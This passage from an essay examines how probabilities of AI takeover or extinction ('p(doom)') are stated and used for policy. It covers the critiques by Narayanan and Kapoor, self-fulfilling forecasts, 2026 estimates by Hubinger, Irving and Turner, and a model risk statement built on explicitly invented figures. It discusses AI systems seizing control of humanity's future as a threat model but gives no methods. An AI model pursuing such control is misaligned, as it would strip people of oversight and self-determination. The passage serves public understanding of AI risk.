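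But Yudkowsky does not say what risk is acceptable, as critics pointed out in an online discussion of his proposal. No policy makes extinction impossible, so "prevent" could mean lowering the chance to 10% or to 1%. In the invented example, caution leaves a risk of 8.6%, which is low enough for someone who wants it below 10% but not for someone who wants it below 5%. The critics also asked whose policy he meant, since different people would have to act to bring about a treaty, a US regulation or a change of mind among the heads of AI companies. There may also be no single necessary policy if any of several would work.

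One defender of his approach compared the problem to fixing a broken door. The defender argued that someone who asks how to fix it wants to hear about the hinge, and that a probability that the new hinge will work is just a distraction. Someone replied that fixing doors is vastly easier than predicting the future.

Others in the discussion defended asking for a probability, provided that the question names the event. They thought anyone who works on preventing an AI takeover should understand the situation well enough to give a rough probability that a takeover will happen, and that it would be strange to discuss the risk at length without ever giving that probability. Asking about "doom" is worse because people use the word for different events, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes.

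The overall figure has only a modest role even in this defence. In practice, the defender relied mostly on probabilities that assume particular facts about misalignment and a particular strategy for dealing with it, for instance when deciding whether to prepare for a world like Greenblatt's Plan A or Plan D. The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both want people to say what they think each course of action would achieve.

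### Are these probabilities reliable enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify it to the people who lose out. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results.

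An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent AI. Astronomers can justify their odds of a huge asteroid impact by extrapolating from thousands of smaller ones, because they understand the physics. Forecasters of AI risk have no such theory, so they rely on personal judgment. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

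A good forecasting record on other questions does not show that someone's estimates of rare catastrophes are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster may overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, yet hardly loses any points for it. Under a standard logarithmic scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI catastrophe are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or take up forecasting.

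The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), also takes the spread of forecasts as a sign that "we are clueless". She contrasts a group that gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most people with one that gave a 0.38% chance of extinction. But part of the gap comes from differences in what was forecast rather than from disagreement. The higher figure runs to 2200 and the lower one only to the end of this century, and killing most people is a broader event than extinction.

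This criticism also applies to conditional estimates, which remove the guess about what people will do but keep the guess about alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the tournament's forecasters especially lacked quantitative models when judging how likely a bad outcome would be once powerful AI existed, which is already a conditional question. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, the odds on human choices may even be the sounder part of an overall estimate. They call track records "invaluable" for geopolitical events, and a forecaster who has often been right about new laws and treaties deserves some trust about the next one.

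Comparing two conditional estimates avoids part of the difficulty. Suppose all the risks in the invented table are ten times too high, so that the true figures are 0.86% with caution and 2.7% with racing. Caution still removes about two-thirds of the risk, but the reduction is 1.84 percentage points instead of 18.4. If a catastrophe is a loss of 100 units, caution that costs 1 unit is worthwhile on either set of figures, but caution that costs 10 units is worthwhile only on the original set. The criticism therefore matters most for expensive policies, such as halting AI development, and much less for cheap ones.

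Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that a policy should also be good enough if the risk is high, and asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, as they claim, if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of one-sidedness by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else could place the burden on the companies.

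Another reader asked how p(doom) can account for human action. If people would certainly deflect an asteroid, the chance of extinction from it is close to zero, but someone still has to deflect it. Astronomers avoid this confusion by calculating the risk with no response. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them, and nobody can say what "no safety work" would look like. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but a legislator can still use them to compare two stated courses of action, because that comparison doesn't need a no-response baseline.

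### How a forecast can change what it predicts

A published forecast may influence the people whose choices it includes. Harford repeats a story from Véliz's book *Prophecy* about an astrologer who knew this. King Louis XI of France planned to execute him, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, and so survived.

For AI, suppose Ruth puts the chance of caution at 30% if she publishes nothing, so the overall risk is 21.5%. Suppose also that each percentage point of risk she publishes raises the chance of caution by two points, because a higher published figure alarms voters and legislators.

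| What Ruth publishes | Chance of caution | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 21.5% |
| 21.5% | 73% | 13.6% |
| 15.7% | 61% | 15.7% |

If Ruth publishes her private estimate, people will react in ways that lower the risk, and the estimate will be too high. She can correct for this by publishing 15.7%, which will still be accurate after people react to it. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954, for election forecasts, that such a figure exists if voters' reactions change smoothly with the published number. But publishing 15.7% leaves the risk higher than publishing her private estimate would, so forecasters who want to save lives have a reason to exaggerate, and everyone else has a reason to distrust them. The conditional estimates of 8.6% and 27% avoid this problem because they stay the same however many people read them, as long as publication affects only which course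 people take.

A warning that works is also likely to look mistaken afterwards. If Ruth's forecast leads to caution and no catastrophe follows, people may say that there was never any danger, but their survival would be only weak evidence of that. In the invented example, surviving under caution lowers the probability that alignment was hard only from 40% to 35%. Surviving a race would be stronger evidence that the warning was mistaken, because it would lower that probability to 22%.

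The L.A. Times reports a related argument from optimists, who point out that people prevented most predicted disasters, such as the Y2K computer bug, by fixing the problems. This is a reason for hope about AI only if people take the warnings about it seriously too.

Véliz thinks attention to predictions of AI catastrophe also raises the risk of one, because frightened people may freeze or hand power to whoever promises safety. But at least one estimate has prompted a call for action. After Anthropic's Evan Hubinger published his estimate in September, Darren Jones, formerly chief secretary to the British prime minister Keir Starmer, cited his comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

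### Three estimates from 2026

In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, Hubinger gave a figure of over 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem. He did not say whether he expected the industry to continue as it was, which matters for updating his figure because Anthropic has since delayed its next training run. The delay is a reason to lower the estimate if he assumed no slowdown, but not if he already expected one. "Over 10%" is also only a lower limit, so his actual estimate could be 11% or 60%.

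Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a higher figure in TIME on 3 October. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving wrote that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he called for a pause. His estimate must therefore combine futures in which people act well with futures in which they don't, but he gave no odds for either. Christiano's estimate was also about 50%, but it was for takeover after the most headlong development.

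Glavred's Russian-language report *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes Irving explaining how he arrived at 50%. He said that some years ago he could put the risk only between 10% and 90%, and that he later decided the honest thing was to take the middle. A reader who sees only the 50% cannot tell this rough estimate from a figure backed by strong evidence, which is the problem Lohn's measure of ignorance addresses.

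Irving also told 80,000 Hours that persuading fewer than ten people might be enough to slow AI development. Those people need to know how far the 50% estimate would fall if they agreed to slow down.

On 23 October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the NDTV World Summit that AI had a one-in-three chance of killing humanity within ten years. RadarOnline, a celebrity news site, reported this in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), so his exact wording is uncertain. He reportedly said that the outcome depends on how development proceeds from here, but didn't give odds for the different possibilities.

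Two of these three researchers, Irving and Turner, acknowledge that human conduct matters, but none of the three says what conduct they assumed for their figure. The computer scientist David Krueger states his assumption but gives no number. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Krueger thinks extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments worldwide change course on AI safety. A government could use that statement more easily than any of the three figures, although it would still have to ask Krueger which changes he meant.

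### A model statement

Naming the event and the deadline, as Tetlock's method requires, would prevent some of these confusions. An estimate should also show how much evidence supports it, because people interpret the same number differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI company can use a 10% risk to mean that they are extremely uncertain, while outsiders think of a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, once offered her own estimate of 15% as a sign of optimism. Rating confidence separately from probability, as the IPCC does, makes such misreadings less likely.

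The statement below uses the risks from the invented table. Its ranges come from varying the chance that alignment is hard between 20% and 60%.

The figures in this example are invented and are not estimates of the real risk. The event is an AI takeover within the ten years from 1 January 2027, in which AI systems gain control of humanity's future and people cannot take it back. The risk is about 9% (range 5–12%) if, throughout this period, every developer of frontier models in the United States and China admits outside inspectors and trains a more capable model only after its latest one has passed agreed safety tests. If governments and developers do less, the risk is about 27% (16–38%). Both figures describe what would follow from bringing the condition about, so someone who merely learns that it holds should also consider why. The main uncertainty is how hard alignment is, and the central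 figures give a 40% chance that it is hard. Confidence in them is low because they rest on judgment and experts disagree widely. A reliable test of whether alignment methods work on systems that people cannot check would change them most. The overall risk is about 18% (10–25%), which gives each course of action a 50% chance and assumes that the choice between them does not depend on how hard alignment is. If people are more likely to be cautious when it is hard, the overall risk is lower. The overall risk is 21% for readers who put the chance of caution at 30%, and 14% for those who put it at 70%.
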